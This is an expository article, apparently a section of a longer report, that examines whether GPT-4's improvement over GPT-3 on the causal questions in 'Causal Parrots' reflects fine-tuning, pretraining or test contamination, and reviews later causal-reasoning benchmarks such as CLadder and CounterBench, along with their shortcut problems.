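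There is also a small piece of evidence that fine-tuning helped GPT-4 with practical tasks. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave 12 tasks to agents, which are programs that let a language model run commands, browse the web and pass subtasks to copies of itself. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was to obtain a student's login details with a fraudulent email. One agent ran on an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had given to outside testers, and another on the released version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further to be helpful and harmless. The released version completed "a few additional tasks".

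"A few" here means at most three, since the best of the study's four agents completed four tasks and the worst completed one. Each agent tried each task only once, so luck could account for much of the difference. The early version also had a disadvantage unrelated to what it had learned, because its prompt could hold only about 6,000 words. The released version's prompt could hold roughly 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words, so it could include much more of the agent's earlier work. Kinniment and colleagues call the result only a "possible example" of improvement through fine-tuning. Nor does the study compare the released version with the base model, because OpenAI had already fine-tuned the early version to follow instructions, according to the system card, a safety document OpenAI published with the technical report.

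Even if all of GPT-4's causal ability came from pretraining, the functional reading could still be right, because developers can put task data into pretraining too. OpenAI disclosed in the technical report that it mixed part of the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, into GPT-4's pretraining data. Researchers call this "training on the test task", which means using training data that resemble a benchmark's task but don't include the test items. Such training might improve a model's performance for much the same reason that fine-tuning does. OpenAI has not said whether it added causal or logical problems in the same way.

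### Whether GPT-4 could have seen the questions

The workshop paper by Willig and colleagues went online in June 2022. According to the system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about two months later. The paper could have entered the pretraining data in that time, but this is unlikely. OpenAI would have had to collect it almost as soon as it appeared and include it in the small amount of material from after September 2021 that it used in pretraining and later training.

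OpenAI kept working on GPT-4 after August 2022. It says it spent six months aligning the model before launch, using lessons from adversarial testing and ChatGPT. The paper could have entered the training data during this time, but alignment usually uses example answers and human ratings, so a workshop paper about the failures of older models would be a strange addition.

OpenAI planned to update the model behind the name "gpt-4" over time and kept the launch version available separately as gpt-4-0314. If Zečević and colleagues used a later version, OpenAI could have trained it on newer data.

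Test material did get into GPT-4's training data in other cases. While checking for contamination, OpenAI found that portions of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had entered the data by accident, and it left BIG-bench out of its reported results. OpenAI also acknowledged that the training data contained a minority of the problems in GPT-4's exams, though it believed the scores were still representative. So we can't assume that OpenAI's filters would have caught the causal questions. BIG-bench includes some tasks about cause and effect. OpenAI did not say which portions had got in, but GPT-4 may have been trained on causal questions with correct answers, even if the ones in *Causal Parrots* were not among them.

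The other route is OpenAI's API, through which Zečević and colleagues sent their questions to GPT-3. On March 1, 2023, OpenAI stopped using API data to train its models unless the customer opted in, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*. OpenAI's *Your data* states that this rule is still in force. Gizmodo (2023) quoted OpenAI as saying that earlier data "may have been used for improvement" if the customer had not opted out.

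The old rule therefore allowed OpenAI to train GPT-4 on any questions that the authors sent before March 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told CNBC that the company did not train on API data and that "we haven't for a while", as reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT*. His remark is too vague to establish whether OpenAI stopped before it began training GPT-4, in which case GPT-4 was not trained on API data, or only in March 2023, in which case API data could have been used for almost all of GPT-4's development.

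The new rule took effect two weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4. It therefore barred OpenAI from training newer versions on the questions that the authors later sent to GPT-4, unless the authors had opted in.

It is also unclear how much GPT-4 could have learned from the earlier queries. OpenAI's *API data usage policies* (2023) defines API data as including the customer's prompts and the model's replies. Here the replies came from GPT-3, so many of the questions are paired with wrong answers, as they are in the appendix to the workshop paper.

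The queries would have been more useful if someone had added correct answers. OpenAI employs people to write and rate answers for fine-tuning, and some of the prompts they see come from customers. OpenAI listed "labeled production data", presumably real requests that people had labeled, among its sources for the fine-tuning that taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. A question about whether A causes C wouldn't help teach refusals, but OpenAI may also have used customers' prompts for the rest of the fine-tuning. The 56 questions would still have been a tiny share of the prompts available.

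Some of the prompts Zečević and colleagues used already contained correct answers. Their chain-of-thought tests gave the models up to eight worked examples, such as one explaining that X causes Z because X causes Y and Y causes Z. The variable names in the examples never matched those in the test questions, so a model trained on these prompts could not have memorized the test answers from them, but it might have learned the method. That would be an unusual kind of contamination, because a model that has learned the method can also solve new problems. OpenAI could have used these prompts only if the researchers sent them before March 2023.

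GPT-4 may have seen the causal questions during training, but there is little direct evidence that it did. OpenAI could settle this by searching its pretraining and fine-tuning data for the questions. It could also state whether GPT-4 started from random weights, and give the questions to the GPT-4 base model, which it has never released to the public.

Outside researchers can still test newer models on new causal questions, but they can no longer repeat the original comparison with GPT-3. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 base models and the text-davinci models on January 4, 2024, according to its *GPT-4 API general availability*. It moved applications that used "davinci" to a newer model, davinci-002, so anyone who reran old test code after that date would have tested a different model under the old name.

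## The causal tests on which the conjecture rests

*Causal Parrots* tests language models on short questions about everyday physics and chains of causes, and on a longer exercise in reconstructing known causal graphs. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3 on the short questions. On the graphs, the result depends on the measure used. Zečević and colleagues also tested two other language models, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT.

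Correct answers to the short questions:

| Test | Questions | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3 with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physics | 36 | 22 (61%) | 32 (89%) | Not tested |
| Causal chains with letters | 20 | 9 (45%) | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) |
| Causal chains with words | 15 | 5 (33%) | 13 (87%) | 11 (73%) |

### Everyday physics

The physics questions describe simple scenes involving rolling, support, collisions, seesaws, weights and tools. A typical one is "A vase is supported by a table. What happens if the table is removed?" Short descriptions like this leave out sizes and positions, so Zečević and colleagues read the answers themselves and accepted any plausible outcome.

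Zečević and colleagues report GPT-4's score as 91.66%, which would be 33 correct answers, but its scores on the six groups of questions add up to 32, or 88.9%. They make a similar slip for Luminous, reporting its five correct answers as 11.11%, the percentage for four.

By this count, GPT-4 answered ten more questions correctly than GPT-3. In three of the ten, which are about weights, GPT-3 answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, or made the same kind of mistake with rock or lead. One kind of mistake therefore accounts for almost a third of the gain. GPT-3 could also avoid it with a small hint. When the prompt said that most people think the metal is heavier, "but in reality", GPT-3 correctly continued that they weigh the same.

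The marking was sometimes generous. Willig and colleagues printed the models' answers in 2022. When asked which of two balls will bounce away if they meet at the same speed, GPT-3 chose the heavier one, although the lighter ball would rebound faster. Zečević and colleagues gave GPT-3 full marks for collisions in their 2023 paper, so they accepted this answer unless GPT-3 gave a new one. They also report that every model except GPT-4 chose the metal over the feathers, but in the 2022 answers Luminous and OPT chose the feathers.

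### Chains of causes

The chain questions state causal links and ask whether one variable causes another, as in "If Q causes S and G causes Q. Does G cause S?" The longest chains have ten variables. Some questions ask about only part of a chain, and some give the links out of order or use other letters.

The correct answer is "yes" to 15 of the 20 questions. A program that always printed "yes" would score 75%, as Zečević and colleagues point out in their discussion of prompting. GPT-3 scored only 45%, so an inability to follow long chains can't be its only problem.

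The 15 chain questions and answers in the 2022 paper suggest that GPT-3 failed partly because it often gave noncommittal answers. Told that A causes B and B causes C, it replied that A might cause C but that the two might also be unrelated. Asked whether A causes B, which the question had just stated, it replied that there was not enough information. But when the chain ran from A to E, it answered plainly that A causes E. If GPT-3 had been unable to combine links, the longer chain should have been harder.

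The score therefore depends on how one marks a hedged answer. Only six of the printed answers are both clear and correct, but Willig and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for 11 of the 15, so they must have accepted at least five others. Several of these were probably replies that there was no definitive answer to questions such as whether C causes A. That reply is defensible because the premises don't rule out a loop.

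GPT-3 got 11 out of 15 (73%) in 2022 but only 9 out of 20 in 2023. The 15 earlier questions were probably all among the 20, since each set has exactly five questions whose answer is "no". If so, either GPT-3 gave worse answers the second time or the marking became stricter. The 2023 appendix prints two of GPT-3's answers to chain questions, and both are the same as in 2022, which suggests that the marking became stricter. Under the earlier standard, GPT-4's lead might have been about half as large.

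GPT-4's perfect score is also less informative than it looks, because a model could answer all 15 published questions correctly without reading the premises. It would only have to reply "yes" when the first letter in the question comes before the second in the alphabet, and "no" otherwise. This rule correctly gives "yes" for whether G causes S and "no" for whether E causes B. Nothing suggests that GPT-4 used this shortcut, but a model that did would get the same score on the published questions.

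### Chains in natural and invented words

Zečević and colleagues added 15 questions that replace the letters with words. Some use a real chain, from rising temperatures to melting poles to rising sea levels, and replace one step with "people walking faster". Others use the invented words "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", or mix real and invented words. Some of the questions state two unconnected links, so the right answer is "no". In one example from the paper's prompts, Sibfan causes flooded streets and heavy rain causes Sibfan, and the question is "Does heavy rain cause flooded streets?"

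GPT-4 answered 13 of the 15 questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 5. The difference was greatest on the six questions with only invented words, where GPT-4 got all six right and GPT-3 got none. GPT-4's two mistakes were on questions that involved real things. Zečević and colleagues attribute both mistakes to assumptions GPT-4 made about the world that the questions didn't state.

This is the best evidence in the paper that GPT-4 was better at linking causal statements. Alphabetical order doesn't help with these questions, and a model that always answers "yes" would get the unconnected links wrong. GPT-4 can't have read what a Quab causes in its training text, so it must have used some general rule, wherever it learned that rule. Still, the questions have at most two links, and six is a very small number to support a conclusion about invented words.

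### What worked examples did for GPT-3

Zečević and colleagues then put worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning and a final "yes" or "no". One example raised GPT-3's score on the letter chains from 9 to 17 out of 20. Four raised it to 20, and with more it stayed at 19 or 20. On the word chains, one example raised the score from 5 to 10 out of 15, and two raised it to 11.

Prompting does not change a model's weights, so GPT-3 must already have had most of what it needed for the letter chains. The examples helped it show this, which researchers call elicitation. On this account, GPT-4's perfect score on those questions need not reflect an ability that GPT-3 lacked. GPT-4 may just have been more likely to use the ability without help.

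Zečević and colleagues object that a model given examples may only be copying them. They think a model shows real understanding only if it can solve the problem from a description alone. They also found that examples can raise a score without showing understanding. Luminous and OPT reached 75% and 80% on the letter chains, but in some of these tests they gave almost the same answer to every question.

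*Investigating causal understanding in LLMs* gives the objection some support. The researchers asked GPT-3 about everyday causes and about a toy setup with colored balls, sometimes including a worked example that followed a different pattern from the question. They found preliminary evidence that GPT-3 relied partly on the pattern in the prompt, not only on the content. They expected language models to eventually solve such tasks from the content.

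However, GPT-3 did more than copy answers on the letter chains. The first two worked examples both end in "yes". After seeing only these, GPT-3 got 17 questions right. Since "yes" is correct for only 15, it must have rejected at least two false claims without having seen an example of a rejection. The first four examples have only three variables each, yet with those four GPT-3 answered every question correctly, including the one about a chain of ten. In *Investigating causal understanding in LLMs*, by contrast, GPT-3 did much worse with five colors than with three. GPT-3 may still have been following a simple pattern in the chain questions, but the pattern extended to new cases, and answering these questions takes little more than that.

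GPT-3 compares less well with GPT-4 on the word chains. Its best score with examples was 11, below the 13 that GPT-4 scored without any. The 11 is also slightly inflated, because Zečević and colleagues tried several numbers of examples and reported whichever worked best on the test questions themselves. GPT-3 scored only 9 with four examples, while GPT-4 scored 15 with three.

Part of the improvement may be in style. Zečević and colleagues think that examples helped GPT-4 mainly by making it answer "yes" or "no" more decisively. GPT-3 hedged more, so it had more to gain from examples. Developers often fine-tune models to change how they answer, so the functional reading of the conjecture is plausible for the letter chains. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on such questions would probably have produced much the same gain. But this is an inference from prompting, since Zečević and colleagues didn't fine-tune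 any model.

The version of GPT-3 is also uncertain. The 2022 paper says only "GPT-3", and the model that Zečević and colleagues name, "text-similarity-davinci-001", doesn't write text, as OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022) confirms. The model tested may have been a version that OpenAI had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, because it consistently replied in sensible sentences, while OPT, a base model, often just repeated the question. If so, the conjecture would have to be about further fine-tuning on causal questions.

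### Recovering causal graphs

For the graph test, Zečević and colleagues used six small data sets, each with an accepted causal graph. One has two variables, altitude and temperature, and another has five: pollution, smoking, cancer, X-ray results and shortness of breath. The researchers asked the models about every pair of variables in both directions, using five wordings such as "Does X cause Y?" and "Are X and Y causally related?" Each "yes" became an arrow, so each wording produced a graph. The questions gave the names of the variables but none of the data.

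They compared the graphs with the accepted ones by structural Hamming distance, which is the number of arrows one must add, delete or reverse to correct a graph, so lower is better. If the true graph has arrows from pollution and smoking to cancer, and a model draws only an arrow from cancer to smoking, the distance is 2, because one arrow is backwards and one is missing. They also reported the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's arrows that are correct with the share of the true arrows that it found. A higher F1 is better, and the maximum is 1. The figures below are averages over the five wordings.

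| Data set | Variables | Distance, GPT-3 | Distance, GPT-4 | F1, GPT-3 | F1, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Driving | 3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Recovery | 3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Health | 4 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Cancer | 5 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Earthquake | 5 | 4.6 | Not scored | 0.12 | Not scored |

Measured by distance, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on Driving, the same on Altitude and worse on the other three data sets. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between wordings. On Recovery, for example, GPT-4's distance had a standard deviation of 1.6. GPT-3 also did better on three data sets, and GPT-4 only on Driving, when measured by structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which a graph would give wrong predictions about interventions. Zečević and colleagues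 concluded that GPT-4 did just "as bad" as the older models on this part of the test.

But GPT-4 has the higher F1 on all five data sets for which they report it. The altitude results show how the measures can disagree. Because there are only two variables, one can work out from the published averages what each model drew. GPT-3 drew the correct arrow, from altitude to temperature, for one of the five wordings and nothing for the other four. GPT-4 also drew the correct arrow for one wording and nothing for another, but it drew arrows in both directions for the remaining three. A missing arrow and an extra arrow each count as one error, so both models have an average distance of 0.8.

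At least two of GPT-4's three two-way graphs came from wordings like "Are X and Y causally related?" The right answer is "yes" whichever variable comes first. The procedure turned each "yes" into an arrow, so GPT-4 lost points for answering correctly. Three of the five wordings have this problem on every data set. The distance therefore favors a model that usually says "no", as GPT-3 did. The standard cancer network has four arrows, so a model that said "no" to every question would have a distance of 4 and beat both GPT-3 and GPT-4.

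F1 has the opposite bias, because it penalizes a model less for drawing too many arrows. Drawing all 20 possible arrows in the cancer graph would give an F1 of 0.33. GPT-3 scored 0.35, barely above that, while GPT-4 scored 0.51. GPT-4 may have had more knowledge of these subjects than GPT-3, even though its graphs were no closer to the accepted ones.

Two of the variables in Earthquake, a textbook example about a burglar alarm, are "John calls" and "Mary calls". GPT-4 often replied that it had no information about these people and could not tell whether they would call. Zečević and colleagues didn't score its answers because they could not decide how to count such replies. The replies were reasonable, since the questions never explained that John and Mary are neighbors who listen for the alarm.

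Another experiment tested whether supplying causal facts would help. Zečević and colleagues took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and wrote each pair as sentences in the right and the wrong direction. They used an OpenAI model to turn these sentences and the graph questions into lists of numbers. For each question they found the most similar sentence, and they drew an arrow if that sentence was in the right direction. The distance fell from GPT-3's 2.6 to 2.0 on Driving and from 7.0 to 5.8 on Cancer, the two data sets for which they had confirmed that ConceptNet contained relevant facts. It rose on the other four, more than doubling on Earthquake.

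This fits their view that the right causal statements can improve answers without any reasoning. The method could still get the direction of causation wrong. When one version of a question asked whether driving style affects the remaining fuel, the closest match was the false statement that a lack of fuel causes driving. The experiment is only a loose analogy to fine-tuning because it did not change the model's weights. It also did not involve GPT-4.

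### Whether exposure explains the gains

These scores don't show whether GPT-4 started from GPT-3's weights, but they allow a rough check on whether GPT-4 did better because it had seen the questions. Zečević and colleagues marked only its physics and letter-chain results as possibly affected, and not those on the word chains, which are absent from the 2022 paper. If exposure were the main explanation, GPT-4's lead should have been much smaller on the word chains, but it was 53 percentage points there and 55 on the letter chains.

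The 2022 paper would be a poor source from which to learn the pattern in its letter chains, because it has no answer key and the models' answers in it are often wrong or evasive. If GPT-4 did learn a rule from those chains that also works for Quabs and Blaongs, it learned more than the answers to a test.

Zečević and colleagues wrote no new physics questions, so a similar check isn't possible there. Exposure could explain some of that gain, although the published physics answers have the same faults.

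The graph questions, like the physics questions, were already public. Willig and colleagues had used the same six data sets and five wordings, with the same number of questions for each data set, 330 in all. Zečević and colleagues did not mark these results as possibly affected by this, perhaps because they saw no improvement to explain. If GPT-4 was trained on these questions, its graphs came no closer to the accepted ones as a result.

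This counts only weakly against the exposure reading. The 2022 paper gives the wordings as templates and shows the models' graphs as pictures, so it contains little text for a model to memorize. The paper's public code included the full responses, but these also came from older models that made many mistakes. But the accepted graphs for cancer and earthquakes come from a textbook published in 2010, and GPT-4 could have learned them elsewhere. It still did not reproduce the cancer graph or connect John and Mary with the alarm.

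## Later models on other causal benchmarks

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 in *Causal Parrots* rests mostly on 71 short questions. Larger tests also put GPT-4 ahead, and later models did better still, although the gains vary a lot from test to test. Comparing released models can show that they got better at these tasks but not why, because developers changed the training data, model size, fine-tuning and later the time spent on reasoning, often all at once.

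### Cause-effect pairs

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues tested twelve GPT models on the Tübingen data set, a standard benchmark in causal discovery research. It has 108 pairs of variables, such as the age of an abalone (a shellfish) and the weight of its shell, and the task is to decide which variable in each pair affects the other. The language models received only the variables' names. Conventional algorithms compare measurements of the two variables, and the best gets 83% of the pairs right.

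For each pair, most of the models had to answer "Does changing A cause a change in B?" and the same question with A and B swapped. A later prompt required a single choice between the two directions, with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, two questions per pair | Accuracy, one choice per pair |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 50% | Not reported |
| text-ada-001 | 49% | Not reported |
| babbage | 51% | Not reported |
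| text-babbage-001 | 50% | Not reported |
| curie | 51% | Not reported |
| text-curie-001 | 50% | Not reported |
| davinci (the largest GPT-3) | 48% | Not reported |
| text-davinci-001 | 50% | Not reported |
| text-davinci-002 | 79% | Not reported |
| text-davinci-003 | 82% | Not reported |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 81% | 89% |
| gpt-4 | Not reported | 96% |

The jump comes between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. The two had similar instruction tuning, but text-davinci-002 had a newer base model, so instruction tuning alone can't explain the jump. Kıcıman and colleagues didn't test the new base model without instruction tuning, so the tuning may still have been necessary.

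They suggested that the ability emerges as models get larger, perhaps with help from the training data and human feedback. But *CLADDER*, by Jin, Chen and colleagues, lists both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 at 175 billion parameters. If that is right, size can't explain the jump.

GPT-3's score may also understate its causal ability. A model that answers "yes" to both questions about a pair gets one right, so it scores exactly 50%. Random answers to 216 questions would typically score about three points away from 50%, but all eight older models were within two points. They probably tended to give the same answer in both directions. Kıcıman and colleagues also cite a result by Choi and others, who used a different method to get 83% on the same pairs from davinci-instruct-beta, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. That is about as good as text-davinci-003, so part of the jump may be in how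 readily a model answers a direct question correctly.

GPT-4's own contribution looks smaller. With the same prompt, it beat gpt-3.5-turbo by seven points, and changing the prompt had already raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score by eight. On 475 pairs from a medical study of nerve pain, the jump came later, with the chat models. They could usually tell cause from effect, while text-davinci-003 still did poorly with the two-question prompt.

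Zečević and colleagues replied that the pairs test recall and that some labels are uncertain. Kıcıman and colleagues' examples support the point about labels. When asked about ozone and radiation, gpt-3.5-turbo reasoned that less ozone lets more radiation through, which is true of the ozone layer. The pair in the data set refers to ozone near the ground, which forms in sunlight, and the model changed its answer when the researchers explained this. Another pair is the stock returns of Hang Seng Bank and its majority owner, HSBC, and either could affect the other. But a few doubtful labels can't account for a rise from 50% to 79%.

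Recall is a more serious problem, since a model that sees only names has to rely on what it learned in training. To rule out memorization of the data set, Kıcıman and colleagues collected 67 new pairs from books published after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 got 98.5% of these right and gpt-3.5-turbo got 80.3%. But many of the facts in the books were already known. For example, one pair is battery capacity and ambient temperature, and people had written about that relationship long before 2021. The results therefore show that GPT-4 can do well without having seen the data set, but not that it worked out the direction of causation for itself.

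The knowledge could also be patchy. gpt-3.5-turbo correctly answered that an abalone's age affects its length, but for age and diameter it chose the wrong direction, giving the explanation that age was unlikely to change the diameter much.

### A test of formal causal inference

Jin and colleagues designed CLadder, also released in 2023, to make recall less useful. Each of its 10,112 questions describes a small imaginary world with three or four variables, states how they affect one another, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes or no answer. Software calculates the correct answers. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. Some worlds follow common sense, some contradict it (for example, smoking affects the shape of people's ears) and some use invented words, as in "zory affects qixy".

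In one example, half of the population is vulnerable to a disease. Vulnerability affects whether people get vaccinated and whether they die, and vaccination affects whether they die. The death rates are:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 4% | 7% |
| Strong people | 1% | 5.8% |

The question also includes overall death rates of 5% for vaccinated people and 4.5% for unvaccinated people. Does getting vaccinated increase the likelihood of death?

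The overall rates suggest that it does. But they can mislead if vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated. To find the effect of vaccination, one compares the rates within each group and weights each difference by the group's share of the population:

0.5 × (0.04 − 0.07) + 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.058) = −0.039

Vaccination lowers the risk of death by 3.9 percentage points, so the answer is "no".

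The example's overall death rates are impossible for both vaccinated and unvaccinated people. If 4% of vulnerable vaccinated people and 1% of strong vaccinated people die, the overall rate for vaccinated people must be between 1% and 4%, not 5%. The question is also easier than it looks, because vaccinated people do better in both groups, so the answer is the same however the groups are weighted.

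The scores, in percent:

| Model | All questions | Association | Intervention | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| text-davinci-001 | 51 | 51 | 53 | 50 |
| text-davinci-002 | 53 | 51 | 57 | 52 |
| text-davinci-003 | 56 | 51 | 63 | 55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52 | 52 | 55 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 63 | 63 | 61 |
| GPT-4 with a causal prompt | 70 | 83 | 67 | 62 |

GPT-4 was again the best model, but its lead over GPT-3 was only 12 points. text-davinci-002, which had made the big jump on the cause-effect pairs, scored barely above chance. Its ability to identify which of two familiar things causes the other evidently didn't enable it to calculate the effect of an intervention. On intervention questions, GPT-4 did no better than text-davinci-003. The table's GPT-4 is a later version than the one OpenAI launched in March 2023, so the launch version might have scored differently.

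With the causal prompt, GPT-4 had to identify the causal graph, classify the question, write it in symbols, collect the numbers, derive a formula and calculate the answer. It identified the causal links almost perfectly and got 99% of the arithmetic right. It struggled most with classifying the question and deriving the formula, getting each right only about half the time.

### Rising scores on CLadder

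Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, gave 13 newer models 1,000 CLadder questions with everyday stories. They then rewrote the questions, once with unrelated effects and once with random four-letter words. Five of the models show the trend, again in percent:

| Model | Everyday stories, all levels | Association | Intervention | Counterfactuals | Invented words, all levels |
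|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58 | 54 | 73 | 55 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 95 | 91 | 70 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 96 | 87 | 63 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 97 | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89 | 97 | 87 | 82 | 87 |

Averaged over all three kinds of story, GPT-4o scored 82%, 20 points more than Jin and colleagues found for GPT-4. Most of the gain probably reflects better models, but differences in procedure may account for some of it. Shrestha and colleagues left out one type of question that needs no calculation, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about five points higher in their study than in the original.

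The larger models performed about as well with invented words, so they can't have relied mainly on remembered facts about smoking or vaccines. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason about unfamiliar causal structures may emerge with scale, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

The two DeepSeek models allow a closer comparison because they share a base model, but R1 was trained to reason at length before it answers. On everyday stories, R1 was 19 points better at counterfactuals and almost the same on the other two levels. Its gain therefore came from later training and longer reasoning, although the comparison can't separate their effects.

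Scores also depended on prompts and tools. The causal prompt that had raised GPT-4's score by eight points lowered GPT-4o's by two. When Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-4o write a program that used a causal inference library, its score rose from 82% to 91%, above R1's. In a sample of 100 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave without this help, the most common errors were misunderstanding the question (42) and using the wrong formula (27).

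Earlier models had also been weak on counterfactuals. In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, González and Nori (2024) asked GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 whether numbers were divisible by 6, and then whether those numbers would be divisible by 6 if they were divisible by 3. GPT-3.5-turbo answered the direct questions almost perfectly but got more than a quarter of the hypothetical ones wrong.

González and Nori used the answers to estimate two probabilities. The first is the probability that a number divisible by 6 would not be if it weren't divisible by 3. Its true value is 1. The second is the probability that a number divisible by neither 3 nor 6 would be divisible by 6 if it were divisible by 3. Its true value is about 0.5, because half of those numbers are even. GPT-4's answers gave estimates of 0.98 and 0.51. But neither GPT-4 nor the older models matched both true values on two harder problems,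 one about sums of three integers and one about sharing candy.

Not all newer results on CLadder are good. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated 31% of CLadder's intervention questions as if they were about mere association. The rate was 44% for Llama 3.3 70B and 48% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet Shrestha and colleagues had found that Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to Llama 3.3 70B, answered 88% of the everyday intervention questions correctly. The two studies' procedures probably differed in some important way, such as the choice of questions or how much working the models could write out.

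### Shortcuts in CLadder

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested models on 9,866 new questions from CLadder's generator. They report that reasoning models now regularly score above 90% on CLadder, but they doubt that the models are doing formal causal inference. The generator builds all its questions from the same templates. Many questions about the average effect of an action start by giving the probability of the outcome without the action and with it. Comparing those two numbers almost always gives the right answer, whatever the causal graph.

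To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of CLadder questions, and it got 87% right. CLadder has been public since 2023, so newer language models may have learned the same patterns. Zečević and colleagues had a similar worry about GPT-4 and their own questions.

The evidence that models saw CLadder in training is mixed. Clarke and colleagues cite a report by Maasch and others that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style unprompted. Shrestha and colleagues found no sign that their models had memorized CLadder questions, but a test for memorized questions wouldn't detect a learned pattern.

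Clarke and colleagues also removed parts of the questions. Removing the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, although the questions no longer contained enough information to calculate the answers.

These results are weaker evidence of shortcuts than they seem. CLadder's generator supplies the probabilities that the correct formula needs, so a model can infer something about the missing graph from the numbers. A good guesser can also beat chance when one number is missing. Suppose a question depends on which of two probabilities is larger, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who sees only the first can guess that the second is smaller if the first is above one half, and larger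 if it is below, and will be right 75% of the time. This strategy doesn't work when all the numbers are missing, so in that case the models must have used other clues, such as the wording or common sense.

Small changes of wording greatly affected GPT-5.2's accuracy, which wouldn't happen if the model reliably applied a causal formula. It got one question right every time, but almost always got it wrong after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about other variables, it was right only 8% of the time.

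Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions with similar phrasing. The leading models scored between 49% and 52%, which is 29 to 44 points below their CLadder scores, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79%. If the language models had used the same patterns as the random forest on CLadder, they should have done well on CounterBench too, and Clarke and colleagues concede that the models seem to rely on something else. High CLadder scores are therefore poor evidence of formal causal inference, but how the models get them remains unclear.

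### Comparisons with people and causal stories

Other researchers have tested causal judgment with questions that need little calculation. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 people from an earlier experiment. The questions were about colliders, in which two independent causes have a common effect. In one scenario, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The people and the models rated how likely one of the three was, given information about the others.

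GPT-3.5's answers often made no sense. It rated the likelihood of a cause between 40 and 90 out of 100 even when the effect was absent. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave much lower ratings. People also tend to think that the presence of one cause makes another more likely, even when the two are independent. GPT-3.5 made this mistake to a greater degree than people do, while the three newer models rated the second cause at about 50 whether or not the first was present.

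Dettki and colleagues then fitted a formal causal model to each set of answers. The answers' correlation with the fitted model was 0.88 for GPT-4o and Gemini, 0.83 for Claude, 0.77 for people and 0.50 for GPT-3.5. They conclude that the newer models came closer to the norm than people did. But they chose the strengths of the causes to fit each set of answers, so a high correlation shows that the answers were consistent with some causal model, not that every rating was correct. People also gave their ratings on a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their answers toward the middle.

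None of the language models fully captured "explaining away". In this pattern, if social mobility is high and one of its causes is present, the other cause becomes less likely, because there is less left to explain. If the first cause is absent, the other becomes more likely. Gemini clearly showed the decrease but hardly the increase, and Claude showed only the increase.

World knowledge can also interfere with causal reasoning. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had language models write short stories based on chains of causes, then asked whether one event in a story caused another. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, which improves her thinking. The job makes her happier in the story, but one would expect it to do the opposite.

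On stories based on a database of real causal claims, GPT-4o's accuracy was 99.8% when the story agreed with its existing knowledge and 67.2% when the story contradicted it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the second figure only to 73.1%. But when GPT-4o listed all the causal links in the story and the researchers read the answer off that list, accuracy was 98.7%. GPT-4o could extract the right structure from the story but often didn't use it to answer the question. In a similar experiment with invented chains of events told from last to first, listing the links helped just as much, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers gave GPT-4o both its list and the story.

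This seems to conflict with the finding that strange stories hardly affected GPT-4o on CLadder. The results may differ because CLadder lists every causal link in a fixed form and tells the model to ignore everything else, while a story leaves the model to decide how much of its other knowledge applies. Yamin and colleagues tested models from 2024, so newer models may do better.

### Newly generated problems in 2026

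*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested much newer models on problems closer to a data scientist's work. Its software creates a new causal model for each problem, generates data from it and writes a story to go with it. The language models can write and run code to analyze the data.

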